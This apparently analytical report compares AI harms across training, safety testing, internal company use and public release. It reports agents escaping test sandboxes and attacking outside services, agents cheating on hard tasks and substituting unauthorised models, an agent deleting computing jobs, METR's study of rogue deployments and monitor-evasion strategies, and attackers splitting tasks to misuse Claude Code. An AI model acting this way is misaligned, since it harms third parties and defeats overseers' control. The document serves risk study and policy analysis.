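Frontier called this a leak in the test software, which UK AISI had developed. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that UK AISI rejected the claim and said that users are responsible for setting the software's limits. Either way, the model cheated by using access that the test setup had left open. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* notes that Moonshot did not immediately comment and that Kimi K3 was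 already publicly available. The incident therefore happened during testing but after release, and anyone with a copy of the model could have made the same mistake.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Phase | How the model got out | Who was affected | How people noticed, and when | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Training | Got past the limits of its test environment | Its developer | Firewall alerts; delay unknown | New safety training data |
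| Claude Mythos Preview | Safety testing | Broke out, on request | No known victim | The model's own email | Models now probe test environments |
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Safety testing, with earlier signs in training | Broke out | Hugging Face, users of other services, OpenAI | Internal alert, 12 days after renewed internet access | Test stopped, research model shut down |
| Four Claude models, Irregular's tests | Safety testing | Connection left open by mistake | Several outside organisations | Search of old records, up to seven months later | Isolation and monitoring required of partners |
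| OpenAI model, Irregular's test | Safety testing | Connection left open by mistake | Owner of one website | Notice from Irregular; delay unknown | Tests paused, safeguards added |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, Irregular's test | Safety testing | Connection left open by mistake | One company | Unknown | Meta began an investigation |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at UK AISI | Safety testing | Access given on purpose | A software maintainer and other GitHub users | Security alarm, three days after the start | Internet access needs justification |
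| Kimi K3 | Testing after release | Connection left open | Nobody attacked | Found by the testers; delay unknown | Unknown |

Only OpenAI's models clearly broke through a barrier without being asked to and then attacked an outside organisation. In most of the other cases, checking the connection before the test would probably have prevented the incident.

### Comparison with the robot accidents

Several of the seven conditions behind robot injuries recur in these cases, especially missing protection and access to something that can be harmed. When someone has to work inside the fence, factories replace its protection with slow robot motion and an enabling device. In the cybersecurity tests, hardly anything replaced the missing release safeguards, and nothing stopped the model when the configuration of the test environment failed. Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on that single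 layer of defence.

OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July after responders had blocked only the routes they knew about, which resembles restarting a machine after isolating only one of its energy sources. The decision in June to let the run continue is harder to excuse, because responders had already seen agents using the package store to reach other parts of the network.

UK AISI also provides better evidence of misplaced confidence than the companies did. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A worker who keeps entering a robot cell because earlier visits were harmless makes a similar mistake. The laboratory's mistake is worse in one respect, because its models were improving, whereas a robot does not usually become more capable between visits.

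Blocked tasks also played a part in both settings. Many of the workers killed by robots had gone in to get a stuck process moving. In the AI cases, the model was usually stuck because its target was offline, a file was missing or the task had no solution, and it then looked for a way round. The similarity is limited, since factory workers are under pressure from lost production while models have been trained with rewards for finishing tasks. Still, it suggests that checking whether a test can be solved is a safety measure as well as good test design.

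The biggest difference is how long the harm stayed hidden. A colleague found the trapped die-cast operator within about 15 minutes, whereas Anthropic took months to find some of its incidents. Records of serious robot injuries are incomplete, but they seldom depend on someone deciding to search old computer logs.

### What the cases leave out

These eight cases are not a representative sample. Disclosure was mostly voluntary, and the burst of reports in July and August 2026 partly reflects increased searching for incidents. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic's search, which uncovered events from January and April. A developer that has reported nothing may have had no incidents or may not have looked. METR (2026) did report an initial scan of its own evaluations, which found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

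Nearly all the cases come from cybersecurity tests, which tell a model to attack something. This is probably not only because of where people searched. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, including training runs and many other kinds of test, and found nothing else of similar severity. But the scan began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed other kinds of harm. ROME and OpenAI's agents in May show that models can also exceed their limits in ordinary training tasks.

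The harm has been limited so far. The known damage has been the theft of credentials, private code and data, unauthorised changes to systems, wasted computing time and the cost of cleaning up. None of the accounts describes a physical injury. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether the harm was limited by the models' limited aims or by good luck.

### The rate that laboratories could publish

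The rate of incidents per run depends on how often the environment has a way out and on what the model does when it finds one:

$$\frac{\text{incidents}}{\text{runs}} = \frac{\text{runs with a way out}}{\text{runs}} \times \frac{\text{incidents}}{\text{runs with a way out}}$$

UK AISI published enough data to calculate the second factor for one test. Every run had internet access, and agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs (8%). The rate was 21% for Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs) and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35), and the other five models had no cases in 44 runs. Given sampling error alone, the true rate for Mythos 5 could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The uncertainty is greater than that because the runs were not independent; some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

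Anthropic's figures give a much lower rate, but it depends on which records count as exposure. The first search found about one break-in per 23,500 test runs. With the January case included, there were seven in the 481 million records of the wider scan, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, although the models had not become any safer. Most of the added records came from work that gave a model little opportunity to attack anyone. Neither rate can be compared with UK AISI's 8%, because neither shows how many runs had an open connection.

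The attack on Hugging Face is also hard to count. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents, or about 0.8% of 90,000. But the agents shared tools and recruited one another, so treating them as 700 separate failures would be misleading. If the attack is counted as a single event, calculating a rate requires knowing how many comparable tests OpenAI ran.

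Laboratories could solve most of these problems by publishing, for training and for each kind of test, the number of runs, how many had a way out, and how many led to unauthorised action against outsiders. They should also give the total hours, because runs can be long; those in the four Claude incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Readers could then compare the rates in training and testing, and see whether either falls when a laboratory improves its barriers.

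Such figures would also let laboratories learn from tests in which nothing went wrong. If a laboratory finds no incidents in $n$ independent runs, the true rate is probably below $3/n$, a standard approximation to the upper 95% confidence limit. Finding no incidents in 3,000 runs would therefore be consistent with a rate as high as one in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 runs without an incident.

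## Risks from models used inside the companies that build them

A safety test usually lasts hours or days, but a company's staff may work with an unreleased model for months, often giving it access to real systems. In a 2025 survey for the evaluator Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Internal use is slightly broader, since engineers keep using a model after outsiders get access, but the risks of secrecy and early access are greatest while only the developer has it.

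### Weeks, months or no release at all

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. According to Stix and colleagues, it finished Voice Engine, a model that generates speech, in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, and then gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity.

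Anthropic held back Mythos Preview mainly because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, an ability that would help attackers as well as defenders. The company's safety policy did not require this decision.

Companies may also have commercial reasons to keep a model to themselves. Stix and colleagues argue that a model able to do the work of AI researchers, the scarcest and most valuable staff at these companies, could earn its developer more if used internally than if sold, and that selling access would let competitors use it too. They point to Safe Superintelligence, which plans to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and so would probably never release the models leading up to it.

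The prediction that companies would cut back on releases has come true only in part. Anthropic offered a Mythos-level model to the public in June 2026, and companies that need to pay for computing power have a reason to keep selling. But Anthropic also has a stronger model that it doesn't plan to release. A company can therefore release models often while its staff continue to use stronger ones than the public can.

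### Damage inside the company

Most of the known harm from internal use has been to the developers. In one case, an agent at Anthropic deleted many computing jobs. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the security think tank IST, notes that nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic said the final version was much improved, though not completely free of reckless and deceptive behaviour.

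Anthropic's staff therefore worked with worse versions than its partners did, much as the engineers who commission a robot run into wiring faults before the operators do. Harm per task is probably higher inside the company as a result.

### Theft and misuse by insiders

In January 2025, METR described dangers that arise before a model is released, including theft of the model. There is little public evidence about how often such theft happens. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice, and if it does, it has reasons not to disclose the theft.

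In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that one of them was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and that the group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. When Bloomberg published its story two weeks later, the group still had access and had been using the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks. The reports do not mention stolen weights.

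Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating the access, but it had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond its outside suppliers or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. The case falls between internal use and release, because the group got in through a supplier's environment after Anthropic had begun sharing the model with partners. It suggests that even a very limited release gives intruders new ways in.

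Protecting the weights would not have prevented this, since the group only needed a way to use the model. Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to the weights, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript from a careers and research organisation. As of May 2026, Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. Such a rule makes it harder for one dishonest employee, or one AI agent with that employee's permissions, to copy a model, but it doesn't stop an authorised user from misusing it.

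Besides misusing a model directly, an employee could alter training data so that later models keep a hidden loyalty to that employee. Stix and colleagues mention this risk, but they left theft and insider misuse out of their main scenarios and did not estimate how likely either is. The contractor's role in the Mythos case comes closest to insider misuse, but the reports describe no resulting harm. The roughly 50,000 contractors who could use Anthropic's models with blocking and logging switched off had an opportunity to misuse them, but that does not show that any of them did.

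### METR's study of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines what models could do if they acted against the company using them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four.

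METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence as a detective might:

- **Means** are the harmful actions that agents are able to take. According to 80,000 Hours, an agent could obtain roughly as much computing power as the employee it worked for, start further agents on it and hide them from casual oversight.
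- **Motive** concerns whether agents might try. They routinely cheated on METR's hardest tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat about 80% of the time on one programming task when it was hard enough. In another case, the same model had instructions to use GPT-3.5, but the account had run out of credit. It found a free model online and used that instead.
- **Opportunity** depends on the company's safeguards. Agents often inherit all the permissions of the employee who starts them, including permission to start computing jobs.

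The evidence on motive shows that agents will break rules to finish a task, but not that they have lasting goals of their own. Even without such goals, an agent could have a reason to take extra computing power, because it helps with many tasks.

To study what opportunities a model would have to do harm, METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic planning attacks as a hostile Claude might. Rein found weaknesses in the company's monitoring but expected that, within days or at most weeks, it would catch a model that took enough actions to do serious damage.

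METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. 80,000 Hours leaves out "plausibly" when it reports that models had all three at every company. The qualification matters because METR assessed what agents could do and did not report finding such a deployment.

The agents' poor judgement was a large part of the reason for reassurance. They made obvious mistakes when they tried to hide what they were doing. Rein also wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models were close to chance at telling them apart. But with only 32 strategies, a model that classified exactly half correctly could have a true accuracy between about 34% and 66%, so the test rules out strong ability but not modest ability.

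The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they had considerable influence over the study. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving its non-public information for the report, so readers cannot know whether another company took part and left. Participants could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR noted this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and made some choices to preserve its relationships with them.

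These arrangements would tend to make the companies look safer than they were, so they weaken the finding that rogue deployments would not last more than the finding that agents could start them. METR's own tests of the models support the finding that such deployments would not last, but that finding also depends on what the companies disclosed about their defences.

METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July do not quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started their test runs. But they coordinated and kept up unauthorised activity for days before the company understood what was happening. This is some evidence that such abilities are growing.

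METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists one later exercise, from August to October, which appears to be a study of Anthropic alone. That study was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, so it does not show whether agents at the four companies became better at starting or hiding rogue deployments.

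### Dangerous knowledge before release

A model can also create a danger by helping its developer discover something. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their tests of unreleased models had revealed mathematical flaws in part of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The companies made their findings independently. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

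The findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers had earlier used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so the company could publish the details. The later findings concern cryptography that people rely on now.

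The hazard in this case is the knowledge, which someone could pass on without copying a model. Nothing escaped from a test environment, and the companies reported no attack. They have restricted access to the knowledge and are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two US government notices from 2 December that differ on how serious the weaknesses are. In one, the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be right if the main danger is to secrets that must stay safe for many years, but the companies have published too little for outsiders to check.

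The discovery is a good argument for testing models before release, because testing gives defenders time to change their systems before the public gets models that might find the same weaknesses. The discovery is also a reason for strong security during testing, since the companies now hold a secret that many governments and criminals would want. Secrecy can probably only delay the danger, because two companies found weaknesses separately and both acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

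### Models that speed up AI research

The largest potential harms from internal use are still forecasts. In one of the two main scenarios that Stix and colleagues describe, a company loses control of a model that is helping to build its successor. The danger could develop in several steps:

1. The company uses the model to propose research ideas, write code and run experiments for the next model.
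2. To make it more useful, the company gives it more computing power and permission to change code by itself.
3. The model produces work faster than people can review it.
4. If the model is secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend, it can gather resources or tamper with its successor's training or oversight.

Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was no public evidence about what access internal models had. They reasoned that safeguards often make a model less useful, and that a company has less commercial incentive to make a model safe for its own staff than for customers.

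There is now good evidence that the first step is under way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

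If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 2, the estimate that AI caused 80% of the increase means that AI added 0.8 and other causes 0.2. But the new pace was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowered the figure to 1.4. At 1.4, the same 80% would mean that AI added only 0.32. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

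Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

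METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February report. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The February report relied partly on a small staff survey, and it did not account for the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

Faster research is not harmful in itself, and it could also speed up work on safety. Forecasts of sudden danger depend on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose a new generation of models takes $t$ months to build, and each generation makes research $s$ times as fast. The time for all later generations together is

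$$t + \frac{t}{s} + \frac{t}{s^2} + \dots = \frac{t}{1 - 1/s}$$

If the first generation takes six months and each one doubles the speed, all the generations together take 12 months. If each one raises the speed by only 20%, they take 36 months. These figures are invented, and the formula cannot hold indefinitely because it implies infinitely many generations in a finite time. Some experiments take a fixed time however quickly a model can plan them, and a two-month minimum for each generation would stop the times from shrinking towards zero.

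Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part of the evidence most relevant to this question.

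Even if the acceleration continues, the fourth step does not follow from the first three, because a model can speed up research and still do what its developers want. METR's study of the four companies found cheating and poor judgement. Both could make a powerful model dangerous, but neither shows that a model has a secret, lasting plan. The forecast's best-supported claim is therefore the one about speed, and its weakest is that models will use their position against their developers.

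### Power gathered out of public view

The other scenario from Stix and colleagues could occur even if the models work as the company intends. A company that could replace hundreds of human researchers with AI equivalent to tens of millions might advance far ahead of its competitors and of any government. If it kept its best models internal, outsiders might learn of its new power only after the company had used it. Stix and colleagues fear that this could gradually or abruptly undermine democratic institutions.

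The cryptography case partly resembles this, because two companies learned something about the internet's security that almost everyone else still does not know, and they consulted the US government on how much to disclose. But they reported the weaknesses promptly and later announced that the weaknesses existed. They did not keep the knowledge from the authorities, and nobody has shown that either company used it to gain power. METR's access to internal data is also a partial check on secrecy, although companies grant it voluntarily.

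To gain lasting power from an internal model, a company would have to turn its research advantage into money, influence or control over important systems. Competitors might catch up first, and suppliers of chips and electricity could notice an unusual expansion. These obstacles make the scenario less certain but would offer less protection if the decisive advance needed little new equipment.

### Rules for hazardous research

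Stix and colleagues compare AI with seven kinds of hazardous research or products: biological agents and toxins, new chemicals, new pesticides, nuclear reactors under development, experimental aircraft, new drugs and new medical devices. They consider the first three closest to AI because their harm can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly.

Across these industries, they found recurring requirements to assess and reduce risks, share safety information with selected authorities, and limit who can use hazardous substances and for what purposes. Such controls can apply before a company has a product to sell. Governments can therefore have reason to regulate what happens inside a laboratory, whatever current laws require of AI companies.

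Stolen weights and dangerous knowledge resemble biological agents in that they can spread from person to person and nobody can reliably recall them. An agent that deletes its developer's computing jobs does serious but contained damage, more like a factory accident. The comparison with biological agents is also limited because authorities often know which pathogen a laboratory has, whereas an AI company may discover what its model can do only by using it. A rule that applies only to models already known to be dangerous could therefore start to cover a model only after internal use has begun.

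## Harm from AI models after public release

More than a billion people use AI, and hardly any of them work for the companies that build it. If harm is roughly proportional to use, almost all of it occurs after release. This is a serious objection to drawing conclusions about AI laboratories from robot injuries, because it can hold even if laboratories have a much higher rate of harm per task.

### AI as a normal technology

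The best-known version of this view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they treat AI as a powerful tool that people can keep under control, as they have other general-purpose technologies. They think that how people and organisations use AI matters most, and that regulators are therefore right to concentrate on its use rather than its development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements.

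On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model rarely has enough context to determine what its work is for. A criminal who wants to trick an employee of a large company might ask a model to scan social media for personal details, pick out a target and write a persuasive email. Each task is innocent by itself, and the same email could be marketing or fraud. The purpose is clear only from the criminal's own software, which links the steps. Training a model to refuse harmful requests will therefore block either too much or too little. They would put the main defences downstream of the model, in email filters, browsers and checks on people who order materials for biological weapons.

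They expect developers and the businesses that use AI to prevent most accidents, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They think regulation should fill the gaps. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo had the best safety results and did well, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to close.

"AI as Normal Technology" treats models that pursue unintended goals as a lesser concern. It gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. The paper calls catastrophe from such a model a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle whether it is. It considers bias, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion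 of trust far more important if AI is a normal technology. These harms come from people using AI to advance their own interests, and they can be severe even when every model works as designed.

Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, reach a similar position from a human rights perspective. They object that imagined catastrophes dominate public debate while people ask too little about what AI is doing to communities now. They argue that if risk depends on context, it is not simply a property of a model that engineers can measure and fix. *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, argues that auditors need access after deployment as well as before, because models often behave differently on real-world data.

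The argument about misuse is strong, but the argument about gradual trust applies poorly to developers. A hospital or bank may try a new system on minor tasks before giving it wider access. Developers often give a new model wide access much sooner, and in several of the break-ins during safety tests an open network connection was enough.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) partly changed their minds. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they write that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They now consider cyberattacks an urgent risk because agents can carry them out without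 human help.

They still regard the incidents as primarily security failures. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that further investment in control will probably achieve more than further investment in alignment. They also think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at concealing their actions. This is a fair description of the harm so far, but the record on detection is less reassuring, since Anthropic took months to find some of its incidents even though the models had made little effort to hide.

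The revision allows for harm that begins in a laboratory, without implying that most harm begins there. It also doesn't affect the earlier claim about job losses or surveillance, since isolating a test computer could prevent neither. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe alignment as only one of many defences, and want society's ability to withstand and recover from harm to become central.

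### Risks named in documents

Two kinds of count seem to support the view that risk lies mainly after release. The first comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks named in other documents. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) coded 1,612 risks from 65 classifications of AI risk, placing 62% after deployment, 13% before it and 25% under "other". Of the risks placed either before or after deployment, about 83% therefore come after.

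The December 2025 version of the repository added about 200 risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Even if all of them were classified as pre-deployment risks and the earlier classifications stayed the same, the pre-deployment share would rise only to about 23% of the total.

But these percentages measure how often writers mention a kind of risk. Exposure to toxic content accounts for 8% of the entries, while cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm account for 5%, but this does not make toxic content the greater danger. The same risk can also enter the repository several times, once from each document that names it.

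The researchers code each risk as its source presents it, so a document that discusses AI only as a finished product would probably have most of its risks coded as arising after deployment, regardless of what happens in laboratories. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) explains that risks spanning the periods before and after deployment go under "other". The theft of a model's weights could go there, since it can happen at any time after training begins.

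### Incidents that people report

The AI Incident Database collects reports of actual harm and near misses. Software has sorted 988 of its incidents by timing, and the result is even more lopsided:

| Timing | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After deployment | 958 | 97% |
| Before deployment | 22 | 2% |
| Other | 8 | 1% |

"Deployment" here means use by end users, not just developers, so a company's internal use counts as before deployment. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline* finds that incidents before deployment never made up more than a few percent of the total in any year. Adding all eight training and testing cases disclosed between December 2025 and October 2026 to the 22 would raise the share of incidents before deployment to only about 3%.

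This imbalance arises partly because the database is meant to record harm from "the deployment of artificial intelligence systems", and probably partly because the public can't see incidents inside laboratories. People can report a fraudulent video they have watched, but not a test that went wrong on a company's private computers. Slides in *Global perspective AI incident management risks responses and gaps*, from the US standards agency NIST, warn that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. If a larger fraction goes unreported in laboratories than in public, the laboratories' true share is higher than 2%.

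Many of the reports also have little to do with frontier models. In the MIT timeline, systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of the incidents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Overview* lists deepfake video as the most common purpose of the systems involved. A cheap face-swapping program can make such a video, so those incidents are weak evidence about where the most capable models are dangerous.

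The automatic coding seems reasonably reliable overall. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two human reviewers on ten incidents. On questions of cause, intent and timing, every model agreed with the reviewers' final answers more often than the reviewers had first agreed with each other. But if only 2% of incidents happen before deployment, a sample of ten probably contains none, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether the software would recognise a pre-deployment incident.

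Larger collections do not solve these problems. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards drawn from news articles. One entry from December 2026 concerns Icecat, a Dutch data company that sued OpenAI for allegedly using its product database to train ChatGPT. The alleged wrong happened during training, although ChatGPT is in public use.

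None of these sources contains a rate of harm, because none records how much people used AI in each phase. If the 2% figure were exactly right and laboratories accounted for 1% of all use, their rate of incidents would be about twice the public's. If they accounted for only 0.1% of use, it would be about 20 times the public's rate.

### Misuse, a disputed death and a theft

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers divided the operation into harmless-looking tasks and told the model that it was doing defensive work for a security company. The case closely resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's email example, because the model was not given the real purpose of its work.

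Anthropic published another report on misuse in September 2026. Millar (2026) writes in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that the report described people repeatedly getting past the company's safeguards for cyberattacks, misinformation campaigns, mass surveillance and the development of weapons, including biological ones. Millar says they often succeeded, but does not separate attempts from successes for each activity. The distinction matters most for biological weapons, because a successful attempt could kill a great many people.

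Other alleged harms involve ordinary conversations. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California who had died by suicide sued OpenAI (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and given him information about methods. OpenAI denied that its product had caused his death. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims* (Neely, 2026) describes a later suit by eight US states, which accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. That suit concerns what OpenAI said about its product, so the states could win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

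It would be hard to tell from individual cases whether chatbots increase suicides. According to the World Health Organization, roughly nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 out of a billion users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A 1% increase would mean 900 more deaths, which could easily go unnoticed among the others. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar difficulty with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm the products cause, whereas a car crash is usually easy to trace to a faulty car. Incident databases may therefore miss some of the largest harms after release, because nobody can identify a specific event.

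The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 cost about $6.3 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism described in November, found that the thieves had prepared for months, holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. The tool belonged to Binance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). In that article, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

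If Segal is right, the $6.3 billion may not all be harm from AI, since the thieves might have found another way in. But the case shows how a company can create a new danger simply by using AI in its business. It also involved far more money than the known losses from the laboratory incidents.

### Experiments on persuasion and biology

Experiments can measure what a model would allow people to do before anyone does it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity. A fraudster or propagandist could use the same skill. Public release matters a great deal because a model, unlike a canvasser, can hold millions of conversations at once.

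The results for biology are more reassuring. In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks (Hong et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that making a biological weapon takes equipment, materials and practical skill as well as information.

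However, the trial tested models from mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026. A trial of this size could also miss a modest benefit, and it provides little evidence about how much a model would help a trained biologist. The persuasion study found a large effect but did not measure how often people would use it to do harm. Both experiments measure an ability, but harm also depends on who has access to it and what they want to do with it.

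### Why downloadable weights cannot be recalled

A developer that offers a model only through its own service can still tighten a filter, close a criminal's account or withdraw the model after release. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, soon after their release, when the US government applied export controls to them.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, share them and run them on a private computer, where the developer sees neither the requests nor the answers. Users can train the model further to remove its refusals. If researchers later discover a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one. A licence may forbid misuse, but the developer can enforce it only against people it can identify and sue.

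A flaw could do much more harm in a downloadable model than in a hosted one. Suppose it causes the same amount of harm each day in both. The developer of the hosted model finds and fixes it after ten days, but people keep using unfixed copies of the downloadable model for two years. The downloadable model then does 73 times as much harm. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the possibility that users find the flaw sooner when everyone can inspect the weights.

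Withholding weights may only delay the danger, though. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If a rival will soon publish something equally capable, the extra harm from one developer's release is mostly the harm done in those months. They accept that restrictions can give defenders time, but would rather put the effort into protecting hospitals, schools and power grids. Educated Guesswork's *AI Security Policy* also argues that society has to deal with the effects of misuse, because sophisticated users can turn to open models whatever safeguards the hosted ones have.

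Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that attackers can adopt AI faster than ordinary users, since a criminal can start using it right away while a company may need years to reorganise its work around it. Slow adoption, which gives society time to adapt to other effects of AI, therefore offers little protection against misuse.

Open weights also help defenders. During the July attack, Hugging Face switched to an open model when the safeguards on a hosted one hindered it. This supports the view that release can be worth its risks, but the decision is still permanent.

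### Many ordinary harms and one catastrophe

Even a perfect record of incidents would not show which phase is more dangerous, because incidents differ so much in severity. What matters for safety is expected harm, which combines how often things go wrong with how bad they are. For each phase, it can be written as

$$H = N r s + p\,C$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks in a year, $r$ the rate of ordinary incidents per task, and $s$ the average harm of one. The second term is the yearly chance $p$ of a catastrophe multiplied by its harm $C$.

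Suppose a billion users each give models a thousand tasks in a year, and one task in 100 million causes a serious incident. Public use then produces 10,000 incidents. If laboratories run a billion tasks in the same year and one in 10 million causes a serious incident, they have 100. In this example, 99% of the incidents happen in public use, even though laboratory work is ten times as dangerous per task.

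Now count each ordinary incident as one unit of harm and suppose that a catastrophe would be as bad as 10 million of them. In this table, only the assumed chances of catastrophe change:

| Yearly chance, laboratories | Yearly chance, public use | Expected harm, laboratories | Expected harm, public use | Laboratories' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0 | 1,100 | 10,000 | 10% |
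| 0.1% | 0 | 10,100 | 10,000 | 50% |
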